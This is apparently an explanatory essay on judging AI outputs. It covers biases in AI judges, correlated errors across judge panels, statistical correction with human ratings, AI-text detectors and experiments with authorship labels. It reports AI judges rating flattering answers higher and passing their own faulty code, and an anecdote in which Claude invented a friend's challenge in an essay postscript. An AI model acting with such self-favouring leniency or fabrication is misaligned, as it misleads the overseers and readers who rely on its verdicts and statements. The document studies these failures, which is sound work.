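Suppose a judge checks answer B to the warfarin question against the criterion "Uses a medical abbreviation without explaining it". The judge should return true, because the answer mentions the father's INR without explaining the term, and the program then subtracts 3 points. A judge that took "true" to mean the answer was good would give the wrong result on every negative criterion, so the HealthBench prompt explains this with two examples.

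Small choices in the prompt affect an AI judge's verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers then gave the same pairs to twelve AI judges, once in each order. In 15 per cent of cases the judges chose the first answer shown in both orders, and in 4 per cent they chose the second. A common remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the results conflict. The researchers also tried three wordings of the prompt, and the same judge ranked first under all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

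Asking an AI judge for its reasons doesn't reliably help, since doing so raised agreement with people slightly in some set-ups and lowered it in others. The reasons are also a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. Readers shown only the explanation for a wrong verdict could tell which verdict the judge had given 87 per cent of the time, so most of these explanations argued clearly for the wrong answer.

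### Output evidence or audience evidence?

If an AI judge reports that the lease memo cites an overruled case, anyone can look the case up, so the report is output evidence. If it reports only that memo A is better than memo B, there is nothing specific to look up, and the verdict's value depends on the judge's training. Companies train many judges on people's preferences and often choose between judges by how well they agree with people. If a judge has learned to predict the partner's approval, its verdict is mostly a forecast of audience evidence, even though the judge reads the output.

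This matters when someone counts both the human's approval and the AI judge's as evidence. In the earlier example, the checklist and the partner's approval together raised the odds that the memo was sound to 2.5 to 1. Suppose the firm adds an AI judge trained on her past ratings, and it approves the memo too. If the judge responds only to the features that sway her, its verdict adds no evidence beyond her approval, and the odds stay at 2.5 to 1. The judge adds information only if it detects something she missed, such as a contradiction between page two and page four.

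Training a reward model on human preferences can also exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on the same preference data. In a sample of that data, annotators had chosen the list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of two answers was formatted as a list. The researchers built new pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. A reward model may therefore turn a slight tendency in its training data into a rule that people don't follow.

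### Flattery and length

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three general-purpose models, as judges. To study sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more flattering, then rewrote the result to remove the flattery, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about 50 per cent of the time.

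The figure for people comes from 100 pairs, so it could be off by about 10 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. It may still understate how much people like flattery, because these annotators were reading answers to somebody else's question. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who rated sycophantic replies higher, were reading about their own real or imagined conflicts. The four reward models, unlike the three judges, preferred sycophantic answers about as often as people did. Companies have since replaced all three judges, so the size of the gap may have changed.

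The bias towards length is smaller, at least after accounting for people's own preference for longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for people on the same pairs. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the two answers were of similar length, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often when it was at least twice as long as the other. As on Arena, some of the extra length may have been useful.

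### Judges that score their own work

When a company uses its own model as a judge, the model often has to score its own answers. Pombal and colleagues examined whether judges are more lenient with their own work, using tasks for which a program can determine the correct verdict. In one of these, the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the judge had to decide whether a program passed each test. They counted how often it marked a failed test as passed. None of their published prompts names the author of the output.

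| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is high mainly because it rarely accepted incorrect code from other models. It was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, and it caught far more of its own failures than Llama 4 Scout did. A ranking based on its verdicts would still be unfair. GPT-5 failed few tests, so its leniency would add only about two percentage points to its own score, but leading models are often that close together.

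At most part of the effect arises because a strong model makes subtle mistakes that any judge would find hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.8.

They also asked nine of the judges whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

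Even when a judge recognizes its own programs and overrates them, recognition may not be the cause. The programs it is most likely to recognize may be those that show its typical habits, including its typical mistakes. If a model misread the task when it wrote a program, it will probably misread the task the same way as a judge, and so pass the program. The ranking is wrong whether the cause is recognition or a repeated misreading, but hiding the author's style would help only if the cause is recognition.

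Self-preference also appeared on HealthBench, where the criteria are less clear-cut. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five AI judges gave it. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bonus. No physicians took part in this comparison, so the bonus is measured only against other AI judges' scores. On IFEval, which allowed a direct comparison of the two methods, the bias was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric scoring. Rubrics therefore seem to reduce self-preference, but they don't remove it, even when a program can check the criteria.

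### Differences by language, criterion and genre

A judge's average accuracy can hide large failures. In the PRIMEAPE tests, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict as people 68.8 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0 per cent, and no other judge beat that. The main problem was that judges tended to pick a winner when people saw a tie. Annotators called 94.6 per cent of the safety comparisons a tie. In the Yoruba safety comparisons, three judges agreed with people only 6 per cent of the time because they almost always picked a winner.

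AI judges agreed with people most in Hindi, but this may have little to do with how well the models read Hindi. Annotators called naturalness a tie in 95.1 per cent of the French comparisons and 2.5 per cent of the Hindi ones. The gap is so large that it's probably partly due to the few annotators in each language having different standards for a tie. One person labelled each comparison and another reviewed it, so Mikhailov and colleagues can't say how often two people would have agreed. They also warn that the sets differ in size and in which models wrote the answers.

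Judges do even worse on creative writing. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, after removing texts with factual errors, poor grammar or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity and style, and the researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen AI judges chose the preferred text 53.9 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent for guessing. Doubao 1.5 Pro had the best result, 68.7 per cent in English. One of the three annotators may have disagreed with the other two, so a perfect score isn't a reasonable target, but most judges scored far below the best result.

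The results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0 per cent of English poems but only 34.8 per cent of English scripts. Each of these genres had at most a few dozen pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50 per cent on English scripts. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so these judges seem to have shared a taste that the annotators didn't have.

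A model trained as a judge may do better. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses, scored 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese. Ying and colleagues attribute these scores to its design, but two other models with the same design scored between 50 and 63 per cent, so its training probably mattered at least as much.

### Why more judges add so little

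A natural way to correct for a biased AI judge is to take the majority verdict of several. This works well if their errors are independent, but it doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, as they seem to for scripts.

Suppose that each judge's error has variance *v* and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The average of *n* judges then has an error variance of

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

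The average of *m* independent judges would have an error variance of *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

so *m* is the effective number of judges. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8 independent ones. A hundred of them would be worth 1.98, and no number of them would be worth more than 2, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation on the main set of 1,000 items was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such case would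 be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 10 to 1, compared with about 10,000 to 1 for independent judges.

The panel also did no better than its best member. On the main set, it scored 72.0 per cent, against 71.8 per cent for the best judge. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli picked out the best judge using the same answers, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge that was.

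Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Across six leading models, the error correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

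Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict of this larger panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. The effective number measures how much the judges repeat one another, not how accurate they are, so a panel of independent but poor judges can be worse than a small panel of good ones.

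Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human labels. If several judges all reject a label that one annotator gave, the annotator may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested part of this objection by reversing up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, which raised the correlation among their ten open-model judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. Random mistakes in the labels therefore can't explain much of the overlap. But the test wouldn't detect consistent mistakes. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer and the judges don't, the judges will appear to share an error when they are right.

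Treating the judges' votes as independent observations also makes people overconfident about which system is better. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but they have read only 100 pairs. In one set of simulated comparisons, the difference between systems was statistically significant 79 per cent of the time when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, compared with 52 per cent when each pair was counted once.

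*JuryProbe* (2026) studies false factual claims that several judges all accept, and proposes checking risky approvals against sources. Panels still help somewhat against self-preference, because a judge's leniency towards its own work is partly specific to that judge. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench with the majority vote of five judges, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 to 4.2.

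### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

A panel can't reveal an error that all its members share, but a comparison with people can. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human verdicts to estimate how far the AI judge is off on average, and then subtracts that error. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as accepting that the judge is biased and correcting for it, instead of trying to build a better judge. The basic formula for a pass rate is

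corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 outputs. People then check a random sample of 200 and pass 70 per cent, while the judge passed 82 per cent of the same 200. The judge was too lenient by 12 points on the sample, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 is 80 − 12, or 68 per cent. This is lower than the people's 70 per cent because the judge's pass rate was 2 points higher on the sample than overall, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average.

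The judge's rate on the 10,000 outputs is known exactly, so the uncertainty comes from the estimate of its error. That depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual outputs, which the pass rates alone don't reveal. On the sample, the judge passed 164 outputs and people passed 140. The difference of 24 could arise in several ways:

| Only the judge passed | Only people passed | Corrected rate | 95% interval | Human ratings that would be as precise |
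|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 68% | 63.5–72.5% | about 400 |
| 30 | 6 | 68% | 62.4–73.6% | about 250 |
| 42 | 18 | 68% | 60.6–75.4% | about 150 |

The 200 human ratings alone would give 70 per cent, with an interval from about 64 to 76. In the middle row, adding 10,000 AI verdicts improves the estimate about as much as 50 extra human ratings would. In the last row, adding them makes the estimate worse, because the judge's verdicts differ from human ratings so often that they add more noise than information. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts predict human ratings poorly. In the last row, the best weight is about a quarter, which gives a corrected rate of 69.5 per cent and a slightly narrower interval than the human ratings alone.

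Kohli reports a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its scores with human ratings can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. In this example, adding the judge could make 200 human ratings as informative as 400 at most. Developers face this limit whenever they evaluate their strongest model, since they have no better model to judge it.

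The correction also applies only to the average of the outputs that people sampled. If the 10,000 outputs came from GPT-5 and a competitor, and GPT-5 was the judge, subtracting 12 points from both scores would not remove its bias toward its own outputs. The developer would need a separate human sample for each system, and perhaps for each language. The method also doesn't correct the verdict on any single output. In the middle row of the table, the judge passed 134 of the 140 outputs that people passed and 30 of the 60 that people failed. The judge is therefore about 1.9 times as likely to pass an output that people would pass as one they would fail, and knowing the average error doesn't change that ratio.

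The corrected figure estimates how many of the 10,000 outputs people would pass, which may differ from how many are good. Suppose people pass 90 per cent of good outputs and 40 per cent of bad ones. A human pass rate of 68 per cent then means that only 56 per cent of the outputs are good. The 40 per cent is plausible because evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted wrong outputs about that often even before the model was trained with RLHF. Having people rate all 10,000 outputs would remove the sampling error but leave the 12-point gap. If the outputs were lease memos, the firm would do better to pay a property lawyer to check the 200 sampled outputs in full and use her verdicts in the same formula.

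## Whether an output's origin is evidence of its quality

Once a property lawyer has checked 200 of a model's memos in full, the firm can use that track record as evidence about the next memo before anyone reads it. People also draw conclusions from much less information about origin, such as knowing only that a machine wrote something.

### Four senses of origin

Whether a person or an AI system wrote an output is weak evidence of its quality, because both produce good and bad work. It also stops mattering once the reader knows how well the particular system performs. If a lease memo came from a model that got only twenty of its last fifty memos right, the estimated chance that this one is sound should start from 40 per cent, whatever the average for AI systems in general.

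Knowing the process and sources behind an output can help a checker judge between two memos by the same model. A log may show that the model opened the current statute before writing one memo and searched for nothing before writing the other. Knowing how a system works can also suggest which errors to look for. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and language models reach similar-looking judgments by very different routes. Someone who overhears a quarrel can use tone of voice and facial expressions, whereas a model that reads the transcript may mistake a threat for a neutral remark, so there is good reason to check how a model has interpreted a hostile email. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that larger models become more fluent without becoming better at tracking truth, which is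 hard to reconcile with the AI-written proofs that Lean has verified. Finding out how often a model makes the expected errors still requires checking its outputs.

Training data is a less direct kind of origin evidence. *How do we know our AI output is good?* (2025), a blog post about evaluation and datasets, suggests that a company could advertise the 10,000 hours that scientific experts spent on a model's training and evaluation. Customers who don't understand or trust benchmark charts might find this more convincing. The post also says that a model can have plenty of data from a field and still do badly in it. Training data can also inflate a model's record, as it did for models that had already seen SWE-bench problems. Details such as the number of lawyers who helped train a model are most useful when nobody has tested the system, and hardly matter once the firm has 200 checked memos.

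### Track records as prior odds

Suppose one source is right 95 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, so the prior odds that an output is correct are 19 to 1 for the first and 1 to 1 for the second. A weak check passes 99 per cent of correct outputs and 30 per cent of faulty ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.3. A strict check passes the same share of correct outputs but only 0.1 per cent of faulty ones, so a pass has a ratio of 990.

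| Probability that the output is correct | Source right 95% of the time | Source right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 95% | 50% |
| After passing the weak check | 98.4% | 76.7% |
| After passing the strict check | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| After failing the weak check | 21% | 1.4% |
| After failing the strict check | 16% | 1.0% |

Origin matters less as the check improves, at least for outputs that pass. The better source's advantage is about 22 percentage points after the weak check and about a tenth of a point after the strict one. But among a million outputs from each source that passed the strict check, about 50 from the better source would be faulty, compared with about 1,000 from the other. Only a check that no faulty output can pass would make origin irrelevant for the outputs that pass.

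Origin matters much more when an output fails a check. Both checks reject 1 per cent of correct outputs, and most of what the better source produces is correct, so some of its rejected outputs are correct. If a memo by the firm's most reliable lawyer fails the checklist, the partner should examine the checklist as well as the memo.

These figures assume that both sources' faults are equally easy to catch. That may be wrong, since Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval made its errors harder to spot. If 90 per cent of the better source's faulty outputs passed the weak check, a pass would raise the probability only from 95 to 95.4 per cent.

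The prior odds also depend on how reliable the record behind them is. Twenty sound memos out of fifty are compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 54 per cent, and the record may not apply to a new version of the model or to another area of law. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that AI systems can do well on one task and fail on a similar one, and that users may not notice when a system has moved from the first to the second. They argue that a system should therefore indicate when a particular answer is unreliable, as well as doing well on average.

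Suppose a model marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful, and is right on 20 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the rest, or 80 per cent overall. A user can then check the doubtful answers and mostly rely on the others. A standard notice that the model can make mistakes appears under every answer, so a user with only that notice would have to treat each answer as 80 per cent likely to be right. Karnatak and colleagues offer principles but no measurements, so a firm would have to test whether its own model's warnings separate good answers from bad ones this well.

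### Whether text screens off thought

Even a complete check of an output's words may miss something readers want. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines two people who think differently but publish identical texts. TsviBT argues that the difference in thinking matters even though readers see only the words, because the right way to interpret the words and respond to their author depends on the process that produced them.

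On TsviBT's account, someone who asserts a claim implies that she believes it for good reasons, that it is relevant, and that she could explain her terms. She also stakes some of her reputation on it, so others can track which subjects she is reliable on. They can question her and trace her claims to their sources. In one example, David thinks Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, the two accusations come from a single source. TsviBT objects that language models produce unsourced summaries of near-consensus, which leave readers no way to discover that claims share a source.

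An expert's sincere assertion is a reason to believe a claim because she is usually right. A model can also be usually right, and people can measure its record over many more cases, so a good track record can largely provide the same kind of evidence. But readers may also want to know what a particular author thinks, what she is unsure about and how she would answer an objection, and they can't learn that by checking the text.

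The truth of a text is separate from its value as testimony. The sentence "The notice period is six months" is true or false whoever wrote it. If a junior lawyer pastes it from a model without checking, it may be true, but it is no evidence of what she found. TsviBT also values literally incorrect writing by someone struggling to express a real insight, because a reader may be able to work out what she meant. The truth of some sentences, however, depends on the author. "I rang the landlord's agent this morning" is true only if the person making the claim rang.

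A verified proof shows that readers don't always need an author. Once the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed its Lean checks, the involvement of Claude and of Alpöge, the mathematician who released it, gave almost no further evidence about whether it was correct. But Alpöge doesn't fully understand the argument, so he may not be able to answer a colleague who asks why a step works.

### Vouching for a model's draft

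A person can also take responsibility for words that a model drafted, as a partner does when she signs a junior lawyer's memo. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for the paper and drafted portions of it. He then checked the literature, corrected errors, rewrote most sections and took full responsibility for the result. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more an author changes the model's text.

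A signature's value as evidence depends on what the signer would refuse to sign. Suppose one lawyer only skims memos, and signs every sound one and 95 per cent of unsound ones. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Another lawyer checks the cases, and signs every sound memo but only 20 per cent of unsound ones, so her signature has a ratio of 5. Both accept the same responsibility and the client could complain to either, but only the second lawyer's signature gives him much reason to think the memo is sound.

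*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026) supports a looser form of vouching. Stafiniak wrote the essay with Claude and credits it openly. He argues that for many people with demanding jobs, the alternative to an AI-drafted article is no article. He also thinks readers should judge ideas on their merits, because good prose was never a reliable sign of good thinking. But he admits he keeps some of the model's arguments and examples because they are interesting, without having reached them himself. His name on an article is therefore weak evidence that he believes any particular sentence in it.

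In the essay's postscript, Claude wrote that a friend had challenged the two of them after reading a draft, and Stafiniak inserted a note explaining that the friend had never seen the article. He caught the error because he knew what had happened, but a reader with only the text could not have, since an invented challenge would look the same as a real one.

### Two forums' rules on AI text

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a related discussion site, changed their rules in 2026. LessWrong's rule, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put AI text in a visually distinct block that names the model. This covers text that a model wrote and a person revised, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code, or facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help but put into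 her own words. The site also automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI-text detector, and now does so for established members as well as new ones.

The announcement cites TsviBT's essay as an influence. Its main concern is that an author who is asked why she is so confident about a claim will have to reply that she didn't write the sentence and doesn't really believe it. Under the new rule, readers can assume that anything outside a marked block expresses the author's own views.

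Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong, objected that the rule as written would cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits it. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A LessWrong staff member replied that people, including some well-regarded members, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do. The staff still said Nanda's posts were fine, and the detector had given them all a score of zero. The staff were willing to make exceptions for text that seemed to express what its author meant, without treating every author's declaration as reliable.

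In May, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some people disclosed uses too minor to need mentioning, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have substantially edited and endorsed it. On 3 July the forum replaced the rule with automatic labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, scans each post, and the forum labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled.

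LessWrong's rule mainly protects testimony by separating a model's words from the author's. The EA Forum's labels let readers decide what to spend time on. Tremlett and Francis complain of posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. They also think fully AI-written posts are currently overwhelmingly likely to be poor or off-topic. If they are right, the label is useful to someone who hasn't yet opened the post.

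In the comments, Brad West objected that this draws the line in the wrong place. An author who puts a model's erroneous research in his own words receives no label, while one who checks every claim in a model's draft still receives one. This is a good objection to treating the label as a judgment of a post's quality. Nick Laing answered that readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell whose words they are reading, and that he wants to know when he is talking to a person. West's objection doesn't apply to that reason for labels, because Laing wants the information even when the post is good.

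### Why it is hard to infer origin from finished text

Both forums depend on a detector, which has only the finished words to work with. Schnell explains the limit this imposes. Imagine that every text comes from either a human source or an AI source, that the two are equally likely in advance, and that the detector knows exactly how probable each possible text is under both. The best it can do is choose the more probable source every time, and its error rate is then

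lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. At a distance of 0.8, even this ideal detector is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A longer text may provide more evidence and so increase the distance, but a cleverer program can't recover information that the text doesn't contain.

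A mathematician, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently, and AI output also varies with the model and prompt. A detector that works well on one group's writing can therefore fail badly on another's. Schnell recounts a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent, so adding AI text made the essays look more human to the detectors. Several of the detectors relied on perplexity, which is lower when words are more predictable, and people writing in a second language tend to choose more predictable words.

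Schnell also describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built a detector specifically for graduate admissions test essays. They reported almost perfect results on those essays, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Liang's detectors are also old. Tremlett and Francis call the detector Pangram "remarkably accurate" based on their moderators' experience, but they publish no error rate.

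Even when a detector is accurate, most of the essays it flags can be human-written. Schnell supposes that a detector flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 5 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 495 others, so only 16 per cent of the flagged essays are AI-written. If half of the essays are AI-written, 95 per cent of the flagged ones are. A teacher therefore can't interpret a flag without some idea of how many students use AI.

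People also mean different things by "AI-written". One student may ask a model to correct her grammar, another may write every sentence from a model's outline, and a third may rebuild a model's draft paragraph by paragraph. Whoever trains the detector has to label each of these essays as AI-written or human-written, and the labels may not match the school's rules. Even a correct label wouldn't show that a student broke a rule or failed to understand her essay.

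A detector's label is also limited as evidence of quality because the program computes it from the text, so it can't contain information that the text lacks. The label helps readers only because they don't have time to extract everything relevant from the text themselves. But a record of how somebody produced the text can show what the text doesn't, such as whether the author opened the cases she cites.

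Schnell therefore recommends keeping drafts, notes and source records when origin matters, or questioning the author afterwards. A company can also build a watermark, a detectable statistical signal, into its model's text. A questioner can base each question on the last answer. Questioning also serves the teacher's real purpose better, because a student who can defend her essay and extend it to a new example probably understands it, even if someone or something else wrote the first draft.

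### Experiments with authorship labels

Researchers test how an authorship label influences readers by changing the label while keeping the text the same. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. They then showed 556 people and 13 AI models pairs of passages and asked which better matched the style. Some participants saw no authors' names, some saw the true labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

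| Share choosing the GPT-4 passage | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

In one study, people and AI models both favoured whichever passage they believed a human had written. All 13 models had this bias, and it was much larger in the models than in people. A second study, in which 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's, found the same bias, with a gap of 25.8 points. AI judges can favour their own outputs when no author is named, but an explicit "AI" label made the judges in these studies harsher.

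The labels also affected how the models justified their choices. In the Cockney exercise, they chose GPT-4's version 23 per cent of the time under its true label and 90 per cent of the time when it was labelled as human. One model praised Wright's phonetic spelling for its commitment to the accent when the labels were true, while another called her version nearly incomprehensible when they were reversed. In the second study, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations by the same model for the same two passages. The model changed its choice in 32.5 per cent of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule, that argument switched to favouring the other passage 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for arguments about clarity. Someone who reads only one explanation could easily take it for an account of the text's merits.

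The 13.7-point figure for people comes from an experiment that used the labels "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so participants may have been responding to a published author's name as well as to the fact that he was human. Haverals and Martin found similar effects with plainer labels, such as "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but tested those only on AI models. Reversing the labels also changes the label on both passages at once, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of one label from the other. Compared with no labels, the true labels lowered how often people chose GPT-4's passage by 7.5 points, and the reversed ones raised it by 6.2.

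In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect on ratings in a preregistered experiment (one whose main analyses are fixed in advance). Each participant read one story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rated it from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend it. Some saw a line above the story naming "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some saw a line naming Claude, and the rest saw no such line. Across the 254 participants in the final analysis, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

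This result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate penalty. The difference between the human and AI labels is 0.20 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.24 to 0.64. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.20 would take about 800 readers for each label, and Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect small effects. They also excluded 43 of their 300 recruits for failing to remember the label. This removed 27 per cent of participants in one of the six groups, compared with 12 per cent in the others, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

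Much larger samples do show a penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, with 27,491 participants. People rated a text lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Michigan Ross, a business school, puts the average drop at 6.2 per cent, which would be about 0.3 points on Todasco and Cesare's scale, well within their interval. The best reading of the two results is that labels have a small average effect on creative writing, which an experiment with 254 people can easily miss.

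A label may also matter more when it distinguishes one option from another. Haverals and Martin had people choose between a human-labelled and an AI-labelled passage, while Todasco and Cesare's participants each read only one story. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

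The kind of text may matter too. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,500 people who read AI-written policy messages. The labels changed who they thought had written the messages, but may not have changed how persuasive the messages were. Readers can evaluate a policy message by its argument, but may care more about who is speaking when they read a poem.

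Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, found that knowing an artist had used AI had a small negative effect on how people perceived, felt about and valued a work, and a moderate one on what they took it to mean. The bias varied with the audience's age, the style of art and the setting, but these factors did not explain all the variation between studies. De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. That fits the writing experiments, which differed in the wording of labels, the type of text and the available comparison.

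### The effort heuristic

One proposed explanation for the penalty is the effort heuristic, people's tendency to judge a work partly by the effort they think went into it. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that the same stories had taken 148 minutes to write when labelled as human-written, 75 minutes when unlabelled and 6 minutes when labelled as AI-written. These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very large guesses. Participants who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.29 overall and 0.37 among those who saw the AI label).

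People may have assumed that a story took longer to write because they liked it, so this doesn't show that believing in more effort made them enjoy it more. Todasco and Cesare tried to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through perceived effort. For one of the two stories, their estimate implies that the AI label reduced enjoyment by about 1.0 point through perceived effort and increased it by about 1.1 points in some other way, which looks implausible. It's simpler to suppose that enjoyment influenced the guesses about time. An experiment could test whether perceived effort affects enjoyment by keeping the author the same and telling people that the story took either ten minutes or ten hours.

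Judging work by the effort behind it can be sensible when effort is related to quality. If a junior lawyer spent two days on a memo, she probably read more cases than if she had spent an hour, and she must have thought it deserved the time. A model's time can't be compared with hers, because in two minutes a model may read fifty cases or none. A log of what it read would be much better evidence than the time it took.

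The effort put into a text can also be evidence about something else, such as the product it advertises. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight advertising studies in which disclosing AI use made people think the company had put in little effort and its product was poor. Disclosure reduced an advertisement's click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, and the effect was stronger for handmade goods. Someone who buys a handmade bowl is partly paying for care, so a careless-looking advertisement may reasonably worry her, though she would learn more about the bowl from a good photograph of it.

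### When a label should change a judgment

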